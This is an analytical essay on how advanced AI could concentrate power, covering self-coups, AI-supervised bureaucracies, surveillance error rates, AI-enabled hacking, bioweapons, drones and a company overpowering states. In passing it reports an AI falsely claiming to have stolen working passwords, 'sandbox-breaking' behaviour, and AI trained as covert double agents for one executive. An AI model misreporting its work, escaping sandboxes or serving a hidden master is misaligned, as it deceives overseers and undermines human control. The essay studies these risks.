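A leader already in office can also take over a democracy without using soldiers, by packing the courts, weakening the legislature and changing the laws until nothing can restrain him. Political scientists call this an executive coup or self-coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He thinks mature democracies are well protected against military coups but less so against executive coups.

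The process usually involves years of manoeuvring against judges, rival politicians and officials. Davidson argues that advanced AI would help the leader plan better than his opponents, if he could keep equally good systems from them. It would also let him do without some of his supporters. Leaders who want to stay popular with a broad coalition have to justify each step with an ideology or an emergency, but one who could hand the work to AI would have fewer people to persuade and could be more brazen.

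In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein applies a similar argument to the American presidency and thinks existing technology is nearly enough. Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern when he worked at the Justice Department. He thinks the real limit on presidents has always been practical rather than constitutional, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay an instruction, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the Oval Office and say "'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen."

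Rozenshtein expects AI to change this. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would run every memo, agenda and draft rule through it. The model would compare each one with what the president would probably want, and the president would check a small sample of its judgements to keep it accurate. Most presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. With such a model, a president could in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit and organic food label.

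The Trump administration has already used AI in a cruder way. In early 2025 it asked federal employees to accept new conditions or resign, and its Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model from Meta to sort the replies. Rozenshtein notes that officials could use the same technique to search every email and chat message in the government for disloyalty.

This control over officials is one of five ways in which he thinks AI will strengthen presidents. The other four expand what a president can do:

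- AI-enabled attacks could become so frequent that emergency powers never lapse.
- Software could detect every breach of every law. Congress set many penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases, so full enforcement would be far harsher than it intended.
- The government could send each citizen a different, personally tailored message, in such volume that opponents could not be heard.
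- Military and cyber operations could start and finish within minutes, before Congress or the courts knew about them, and use AI that nobody could fully explain.

Rozenshtein argues persuasively that delay and confusion in a bureaucracy protect people. But he may underestimate how well officials adapt. Mao's officials learned to report the harvests he wanted, and American officials could learn to write memos that pass review by the president's AI model and then do something else. A model trained on a president's past statements could also only estimate what he wants in a new situation. Rozenshtein's argument is strongest for reading and writing work, and it leaves open who would make arrests or fire weapons.

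### The engineers behind the throne

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier accept much of this in *The AI Autocrat* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. They agree that autocrats can use AI to get around the loyalty-competence trade-off, either by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them. But they object that the ruler then depends on whoever runs the AI.

The clearest case of automated monitoring of officials comes from China. According to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found the system intolerable and began switching it off in 2019. The case shows that such monitoring can work, but officials could get rid of it while the state still needed them.

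Russian television has started replacing people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. She was pleased that they need no salary and that the police won't search their homes. They also won't protest as Marina Ovsyannikova, a television editor, did in March 2022, when she ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine.

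Gunitsky and Schneier call the staff who build, maintain and retrain a ruler's AI systems "digital praetorians", after the Roman imperial guard, which once auctioned off the empire. Their work is too technical for a ruler to evaluate. They can decide which threats he hears about, or delay an alarm by a few hours. During the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler who relied on software could be unaware of a mutiny if the software's engineers had made a deal with the rebels.

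Russia has shown how much it values such people. When IT specialists began to leave after the 2022 invasion, the government let tech workers defer conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it called up reservists seven months later, it exempted IT workers. Gunitsky explains that a regime cannot know which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep the whole profession happy.

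But the Russian engineers won privileges, not influence over the war. Those who objected most could leave, and enough of the rest stayed to keep the state's systems running. They fit La Boétie's description of people who share in a tyrant's plunder. Their case is good evidence that a ruler must reward his engineers, but it gives little reason to expect them to stop him from killing anyone.

Most autocrats also have to get their AI from abroad. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the country's main AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had to shut them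 off for all customers until the end of the month. An order from Washington could stop the work of an Emirati government that ran on American models.

This is a serious problem for a Gulf monarch, but a much smaller one for the people who control the most advanced AI. An American president can give such orders himself. The head of an AI company already employs the engineers, and may understand their work well enough to notice sabotage. Other countries' dependence on foreign suppliers further concentrates power in these few people.

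How long anyone will need the engineers depends on how soon AI can build and maintain AI. Gunitsky thinks AI systems will need human staff for the foreseeable future, though a prominent researcher told him that the systems would soon be fully autonomous. Recent company figures give some support to both views. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

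OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. That was the kind of work they did worst, and a ruler would need it to keep a surveillance system running.

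Success on single tasks also overstates how much AI can do alone. If a job consists of five such tasks, each depends on the one before, and the agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, it completes the whole job with probability *p*⁵. That is about 2 percent when *p* is 46 percent, 59 percent when *p* is 90 percent, and 95 percent when *p* is 99 percent. The calculation is too pessimistic because agents can retry when they notice a failure, but it shows why a company can automate a quarter of its research and still need its staff, and how fast that could change as *p* rises. The engineer objection is right about 2026, but it is not a safe assumption for the 2030s, because the agents' success rate doubled in seven months.

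Automation could even make a ruler less safe while he still depends on a few engineers. Selectorate theory predicts that he must pay a few indispensable supporters very highly, and five engineers can agree on a plot more easily than five thousand officials. But a plot takes time, so the engineers are less of a danger to someone who needs their systems to work for a single week than to someone who wants to govern for decades.

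### False alarms and blind spots

Even if the engineers are loyal, their systems make mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that a regime looking for enemies has to choose between two kinds of error. Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to set the score that triggers an alarm. If it is set low, the police harass and anger many harmless people, and if it is set high, real opponents escape notice.

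Their example is a population of a million that includes ten real threats. Suppose that the software correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It catches all ten, or nearly all, but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The share of flagged people who are real threats is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the share of threats in the population, *s* is the chance that the software flags a threat, and *f* is the chance that it flags an innocent person. Here *b* is 0.00001, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

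A regime could respond by raising the threshold, but the software would then miss more threats. How many more depends on how good the software is. The table below compares the system in the example with a weaker one that, at a balanced threshold, would correctly classify 90 percent of threats and 90 percent of innocent people. The comparison assumes that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

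| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught by the 99 percent system | Threats caught by the 90 percent system |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.4 |

With the weaker system, the regime must flag about 10,000 harmless people to catch even six of its ten enemies. With the stronger system, it can catch eight while flagging only a hundred. Better software changes the numbers that go into the formula, so Anastasopoulos and Lian are right only about the formula itself when they write that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. AI could also take a second, closer look at everyone on the first list, a job that used to need a great many analysts. The regime would still have to trade missed enemies against harmless people flagged, but that trade-off could become much less of a burden.

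Their other reasons for doubt are stronger. People avoid doing what they know the software looks for. They use code words, leave their phones at home or, like the Chinese protesters of November 2022, hold up blank sheets of paper. A second check would often miss the same code words as the first. Officials also distort the data, hiding unrest when their superiors want calm and inventing threats when those superiors want vigilance.

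The Chinese government's response to Covid shows both errors. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine someone to their home. The app wrongly confined many people, who often got no explanation and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anger about such controls contributed to the nationwide protests that November. The protests and the strain on the economy helped push the government to abruptly lift most of its restrictions on 7 December, a swing that Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash".

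False alarms restrain a ruler without scruples only if they provoke strikes, riots or disloyalty among people he needs. Otherwise he will accept 10,000 wrongful arrests to catch ten opponents. Stalin's police shot people to fill quotas, and the men who set the quotas did not care whether the victims were innocent. A ruler who needs fewer people has less to fear from such mistakes.

### Seeing and enforcing

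After software identifies an opponent, someone still has to arrest him. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance isn't enforcement, because the people who carry out coercion can still shirk, disobey or change sides.

Lian is right that rulers still depend on enforcers, but in Iran that dependence saved very few lives. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women went on defying it. In January 2026, millions of people joined the largest protests since the revolution of 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that more than 30,000 people may have died. The cameras did not prevent the uprising, and the government still needed people to do the killing. It had no trouble finding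 them, partly because it could bring in foreigners with no ties to the protesters.

China's experience is similar, with less bloodshed. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests. It has found that dissent keeps rising despite some of the most advanced surveillance in the world. Some of that rise could reflect better counting, and nobody knows how many protests the surveillance prevented. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that the Communist Party's control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations.

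In Xinjiang, where surveillance of the Uyghur population is most intense, software combines biometric data, phone tracking and risk scores. The authorities recruited tens of thousands of additional police while building this system. Better surveillance gave the state more people to detain, which created more work for human guards.

However, some enforcement no longer needs an officer. Where people depend on an app to travel, work or pay, the state can punish them by changing an entry in a database. The depositors in Henan could not board a train, although nobody had arrested them. Guards still have to stop anyone who ignores the red code, but most people comply. A ruler can therefore control people's daily lives with fewer officers, but he can't yet use this method to put down a crowd that has stopped obeying.

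### How much have governments automated?

Plans to replace people with AI are most advanced in ministries. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the US government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. The list counts projects, not officials replaced, and the projects range from summarising documents to influencing decisions about nuclear reactor safety. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. Both he and the Emirati prime minister were describing plans, and neither has shown that a ministry can run without its staff.

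Police forces mostly use AI to find people. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* quotes the head of Russia's Investigative Committee as saying that its software searches terabytes of video and has identified hundreds of suspects. American immigration authorities are getting tools to pick out targets for deportation (Bernard 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*), and the FBI uses algorithms to rank thousands of tips a day. In all these cases, officers still make the arrests. AI may be most useful to governments that never had China's network of local informants. Carrozza and colleagues warn that such governments can now buy ready-made surveillance systems, which may help countries sliding into autocracy more than they help established dictatorships.

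Armies have automated the analysis of information much more than the use of force. Rozenshtein cites Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse video and lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. A regime that cut all the work of a massacre by the same factor would need 2,000 helpers instead of 200,000, and its harm per participant would be a hundred times higher. But Maven replaced analysts, and AI has not replaced the soldiers who hold a city, search houses or guard prisoners on a similar scale.

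Machines that fight without a human operator exist, but only in narrow roles. An AI-controlled F-16 has flown mock dogfights against human pilots, and the Pentagon has detailed procedures for developing autonomous lethal weapons. In the war in Ukraine, drones came to cause most of the casualties, but human crews launched and repaired them and usually chose the targets. Both armies still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers. A ruler in 2026 could not occupy a hostile city with machines alone. Killing its residents from a distance already takes far fewer soldiers than occupying it, and AI is reducing the number needed to kill them faster than the number needed to govern the survivors.

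## What could a few people with the most advanced AI destroy?

Advanced AI could help a small group attack the computers that run power and water systems, design a disease, build millions of armed drones, or block an enemy's missiles so well that the group could start a nuclear war without fearing retaliation. The AI's owners could also do harm more slowly, by leaving people to go hungry once nobody needs their work.

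In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) break the route to catastrophe into steps, including the first harmful act, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover. They warn that evidence for one step does not establish the others. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns the first step.

### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

The evidence is strongest for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026, could find and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026). Organisations have usually fixed the flaws they disclose, so much of this is good news. Mythos 5.2, which followed in November,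 is even better at finding bugs, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run. In an offline test, the model studied fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input and for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

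Criminals and spies already use AI to hack. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 27 reported attacks involving AI in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. AI did some of the attacking itself in 79 of the 177, compared with 13 of the 80 the year before. The database counts published reports, so growing interest in the subject may explain part of the rise. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only a few points. Few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that did not work.

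Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). But a poll would not reveal a government's preparations to attack a power grid.

To kill large numbers of people, attackers would have to use their access to computers to cause lasting physical damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and engineers restored it within hours by working the switches by hand. The Stuxnet worm wrecked perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but American and Israeli agencies reportedly spent years developing it. Nobody has traced even a hundred deaths to a single cyberattack. A blackout that lasted for months across a continent could kill far more people by cutting off clean water, heating and medicine. It is still conjecture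 that AI might make such a blackout more likely by letting attackers hit thousands of sites at once, too many for the available crews to repair quickly.

### Biological weapons

A pathogen copies itself, so a small group would not have to make a weapon for every victim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. They argue that an engineered disease could be worse, and that a single release could kill most people on Earth if nobody had prepared. Even a disease that killed 1 percent of humanity would cause about 80 million deaths, nearly twice as many as the highest common estimate for the Great Leap Forward.

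AI systems do very well in written tests of the relevant knowledge. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent of questions correctly, while expert virologists scored 22 percent on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63 percent, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give real help to people with basic scientific training, so it added safeguards. OpenAI took similar precautions two months later. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, backed by more than thirty governments, noted that several developers had done the same.

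Even with a good plan, building a working weapon is hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed for work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The result fits Danzig's explanation that Aum Shinrikyo's biologists failed because they lacked practical skill. However, AI has improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

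Heads of government and heads of companies can hire experts, so beginners are also the wrong people to study if they are the worry. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons without AI. For a group with that kind of money, AI would matter if it let fifty people do the work of thousands, or if it could design something new. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They deliberately kept viruses that infect people out of the training data. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The experiment shows that AI can design a very small virus closely based on a natural one, but that most designs fail and somebody has to test them in a laboratory.

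MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention "mirror" bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Nobody has made one. Attackers using any such weapon would have to protect themselves from it, and making enough vaccine for a ruling group and the people it depends on would be hard to hide.

### Armed drones

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. They allow each drone a space of 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres but mistakenly give its volume as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. With the correct figure, eight billion drones would take up 256,000 cubic metres and would still just fit in their hangar, which holds about 260,000.

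Storing the drones would be easier than making or delivering them. The world's phone makers ship a little over a billion smartphones a year, so an industry of that size would need six or seven years to make eight billion drones. Such small drones could not fly far on their batteries, so someone would have to bring them close to their victims. Even if half of them failed, 90 million drones could kill 45 million people, roughly the record for total deaths, and the same industry could make that many in about a month.

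No army has used anything like this, and the drones in Ukraine still need human crews. AI can already steer drones and might well design cheaper ones, but attackers would still need factories, explosives and transport, all of which are hard to hide. Nets, guns and jammers also stop many drones, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think a swarm currently costs much less than a defence against it.

### Weapons that undo nuclear deterrence

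A nuclear power that could stop its enemies' missiles could attack without fear of retaliation, but it would have to stop nearly all of them. If an enemy fires *n* warheads and the defence stops each one independently with probability *q*, the chance that none gets through is *qⁿ*. One American missile submarine carries roughly a hundred warheads, so the chance of stopping all of them is about *q¹⁰⁰*.

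| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all 100 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.003 percent |
| 99 percent | 37 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

This assumes that the failures are independent. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. AI might help by designing better interceptors, tracking submarines or disabling an enemy's command system. No public evidence shows that it can do any of these well enough. Somebody would also have to build and test thousands of interceptors and sensors, and rivals would probably notice.

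MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country might attack first if it expected a defence to make its rival invulnerable soon. They also expect that an economy with automated factories could build far larger nuclear arsenals. They think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals many times larger.

These weapons would mostly strengthen heads of government. The head of an AI company has no warheads, so a perfect missile defence would protect him but would not let him destroy a country.

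### People whose work nobody needs

Rulers have usually needed their subjects' labour. If AI and robots did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of machines and land, unless governments redistributed it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that everyone else would find it increasingly hard to regain influence by working.

People can starve while there is food to buy. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that this happened in Bengal in 1943, when about three million people died. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but prices had risen much faster than the wages of rural labourers. Critics think the official harvest figures were too high and that there was a real shortage. Either way, the labourers died because they could not afford food and the government was slow to provide it.

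People everywhere could lose their wages in a similar way, but neglect alone would not starve the whole world. Hundreds of millions of families grow at least some of their own food. People without an income would also steal, move or revolt, so to starve them, somebody would have to keep them away from farmland and warehouses. Feeding everyone would also be cheap. Two dollars' worth of food a day for eight billion people costs about $6 trillion a year, or a twentieth of the world's output. If automation made the economy ten times larger, the cost would fall to about half a percent of output.

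A rich economy could harm people as a side effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the extreme example of fusion plants that produce half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight. Their waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

### Could a lead of a few months overpower a state?

All of these weapons would be more dangerous if one group had much better AI than everybody else. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a company might gain such a lead almost by accident.

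She argues that as AI gets better at hacking, fraud and propaganda, governments will need AI to protect them from other people's AI. At present they can choose among several companies with similar products. But if AI became as good as people at AI research and progress sped up enormously, a company a few months ahead would have far more capable systems than its rivals, and only its own AI could defend anyone against it.

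Cotra describes two ways the company could use this power. It could train its AI to obey the chief executive and then sell it to the police and the armed forces, so that the government would in effect be full of double agents. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The size of the lead depends on how fast capability doubles:

gap in capability = 2^(*L*/*D*)

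Here *L* is the lead in months and *D* is the number of months capability takes to double. A three-month lead means about 1.2 times the capability if capability doubles every year, and 8 times if it doubles every month.

| Lead | Doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3.5 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 128 |

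The 3.5-month column is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of task that AI models could finish in 2024 and 2025. The gap could also keep widening. In a toy example by MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, *e* raised to the power *t*², but one started one unit of time earlier. The earlier one is about 20 times larger than the other at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2.

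It is harder to say what a factor of 8 would mean in a fight, because an AI that can finish eight-day tasks is not eight times as strong as one that can finish one-day tasks. The number of chips also matters. OpenAI, the largest user among the leading developers, had about 9 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it got eight times as much work out of each chip as everybody else, it could still do only about four-fifths as much AI work as everybody else combined.

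Time is a bigger problem for the company. If its lead stays at three months, its rivals can do in March what it could do in December, so it would have to turn its advantage into control before then. Tesla's Shanghai plant, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite as an example of extremely fast factory building, took ten months. A company could not design a new weapon, build the factories and equip an army in three. It could do a great deal with software in that time, such as breaking into networks or taking over military machines that others had already built. Cotra's argument is therefore much more convincing for a country whose armed forces have already automated.

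The government could also act first, since it controls the land the data centres stand on. A reader named Linch commented on Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the president's officials deciding what the AI was trained to do. That would give the same power to a different small group.

### How far ahead is the leader?

In November 2026 no company was far ahead, at least among the models on sale. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points on 9 November, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 26 November the two companies' best public models were level at about 174 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 in October, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described Google as closer to the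 front than at any time since February.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points, or about four months, in early 2026. By that measure, Anthropic's five-point lead equaled two or three months of progress, and it lasted less than three weeks. The gap between countries is larger. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. With yearly doubling, a seven-month lead is a factor of 1.5. With monthly doubling, it would be a factor of 128, so an American president would have more reason than any company head to think he could overpower a rival.

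Public models may give a false picture, because companies keep their newest ones for themselves. Cotra's second route to power depends on exactly this.

### Is progress speeding up?

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings of a METR team that examined the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,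 as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers' work to speed up about ten times. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more chips, so if the supply of chips grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because new ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a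 year.

In November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a chart of its models' pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to carry out tasks, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Parekh reads the chart as showing a loss of about 0.76 for OpenAI's best public model and 0.73 for an unreleased one. At the recent pace, that gap is two or three months of progress.

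There are several reasons for doubt. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss leaves out everything models learn in later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw thinks OpenAI struggled to scale up its models for two years, then got the benefits of two years' ordinary research all at once. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. METR has suggested this may be because models differ in how well they use long answers, but calls this a hypothesis, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

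Anthropic's figures may have a simpler explanation, which the blogger nostalgebraist gives in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024): Anthropic may only have been late to adopt a method that OpenAI already used. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason step by step before they answer, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once. Epoch AI also finds that its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, which was too early for AI agents to have been the cause.

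Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of whether AI is speeding up the lab's progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The next month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

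Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is unclear whether progress across the whole field has, or whether the acceleration will continue. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. If the 3.5-month doubling time has since halved, a three-month lead would be a factor of 3.3, well above 1.2 but well below the 8 that monthly doubling would give. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

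### If the weapons spread

Cotra's argument holds only if the leader keeps its best AI to itself, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about dangerous abilities becoming common. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (a mix of benefit and harm), but someone may one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

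Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Most people would never use one, but someone would. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes by individuals and at making countries cooperate. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, which today would be about 1.2 billion people.

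The danger comes from numbers. If *N* people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 200 powerful people each pose a yearly risk of one in 10,000, their combined risk is about 2 percent a year. If a million ordinary people each pose a yearly risk of one in a million, their combined risk is 63 percent. The larger group is much more dangerous, even though each of its members is a hundred times less dangerous than each of the 200. These figures assume that people act independently and that nobody stops them.

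Hacking fits Bostrom's picture best. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the top closed models of six or seven months earlier on cybersecurity. A company's exclusive abilities in this field therefore soon become available to anybody with a computer. Biology fits less well while practical skill remains a barrier, but it would fit perfectly if that barrier disappeared. Missile defences and drone factories hardly fit at all, because they need so much money and equipment.

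Bostrom also thought governments could be dangerous. In one of his cases, a technology makes a nuclear first strike look safe, so a few governments are tempted to destroy their rivals or fear that a rival will strike first if they wait. His hypothesis therefore includes the main way AI could make existing rulers more destructive.

### One group or many?

The two dangers would be unprecedented in different ways. A ruler has more ways to kill on a large scale, since he can combine new weapons with the army and nuclear arsenal he already has. But a disease that spreads by itself could kill as many people whether a president or a cult released it. Either could kill more than 45 million people, and perhaps 700 million, which would match the share of humanity the Mongols killed. On extinction, Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live far apart and in very different conditions, so anyone who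 predicts it has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt.

Small groups would set the more extreme record for deaths per participant. If a dozen people killed a million, they would have killed about 83,000 each, more than twice the 36,000 per participant in a large nuclear war. If a group of 200 with exclusive control of AI killed ten million, they would have killed 50,000 each. One person with a cheap enough weapon could exceed both groups' figures.

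The danger of permanent control is much greater from a single group that alone has the best AI, because it could use that AI to prevent anyone else from catching up. A cult that releases a disease has no means of governing the survivors, and its rivals would have the same weapons.

Small groups could still help to bring about permanent rule. Bostrom's most extreme remedy for cheap weapons is a worldwide surveillance system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers step in when it finds something suspicious. He knew a tyrant could abuse it. But if an engineered plague killed millions of people, many survivors might accept the system, and whoever controlled the AI would then be watching everyone.

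## Does it matter whether the people in control are amoral?

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis predicted that a small group of people would one day gain power over everyone else and have no morality at all left to guide them in using it.

### Lewis's Conditioners

Lewis thought that "man's conquest of nature" is always a power that some people hold over others. A passenger who pays for a flight has no power over the aeroplane, because its owners can refuse to carry him and an air force can use the same machine to bomb him. Each generation also has power over later ones. Lewis imagined an age that could shape its descendants' minds through selective breeding, education and psychology. A minority would do the shaping, so the conquest of nature would end in the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". One or two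 hundred people decide what frontier AI does today, which is close to Lewis's number.

Lewis called these rulers the Conditioners. Earlier teachers were themselves bound by the morality they passed on. Lewis thought the great traditions shared its core, which he called the Tao. The Conditioners, by contrast, would regard conscience as a mechanism that they could build to order. They could not use their own consciences to decide which kind to build, since those would be products of the same mechanism. They would have only their impulses to guide them. Lewis did not assume they would be cruel. Some of their impulses might be kind, but they would have no reason to prefer the kind ones, and their choices would depend on things like heredity, digestion and the weather.

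The first part of Lewis's argument is sound as a warning, but power over nature doesn't always end up with a few people. His examples included contraceptives, which hundreds of millions of people now use for their own purposes. The idea that one generation could fix the values of later ones was speculation in 1943. It is less far-fetched now that companies choose which values to train into AI systems, although nobody has shown that they can fix people's values too.

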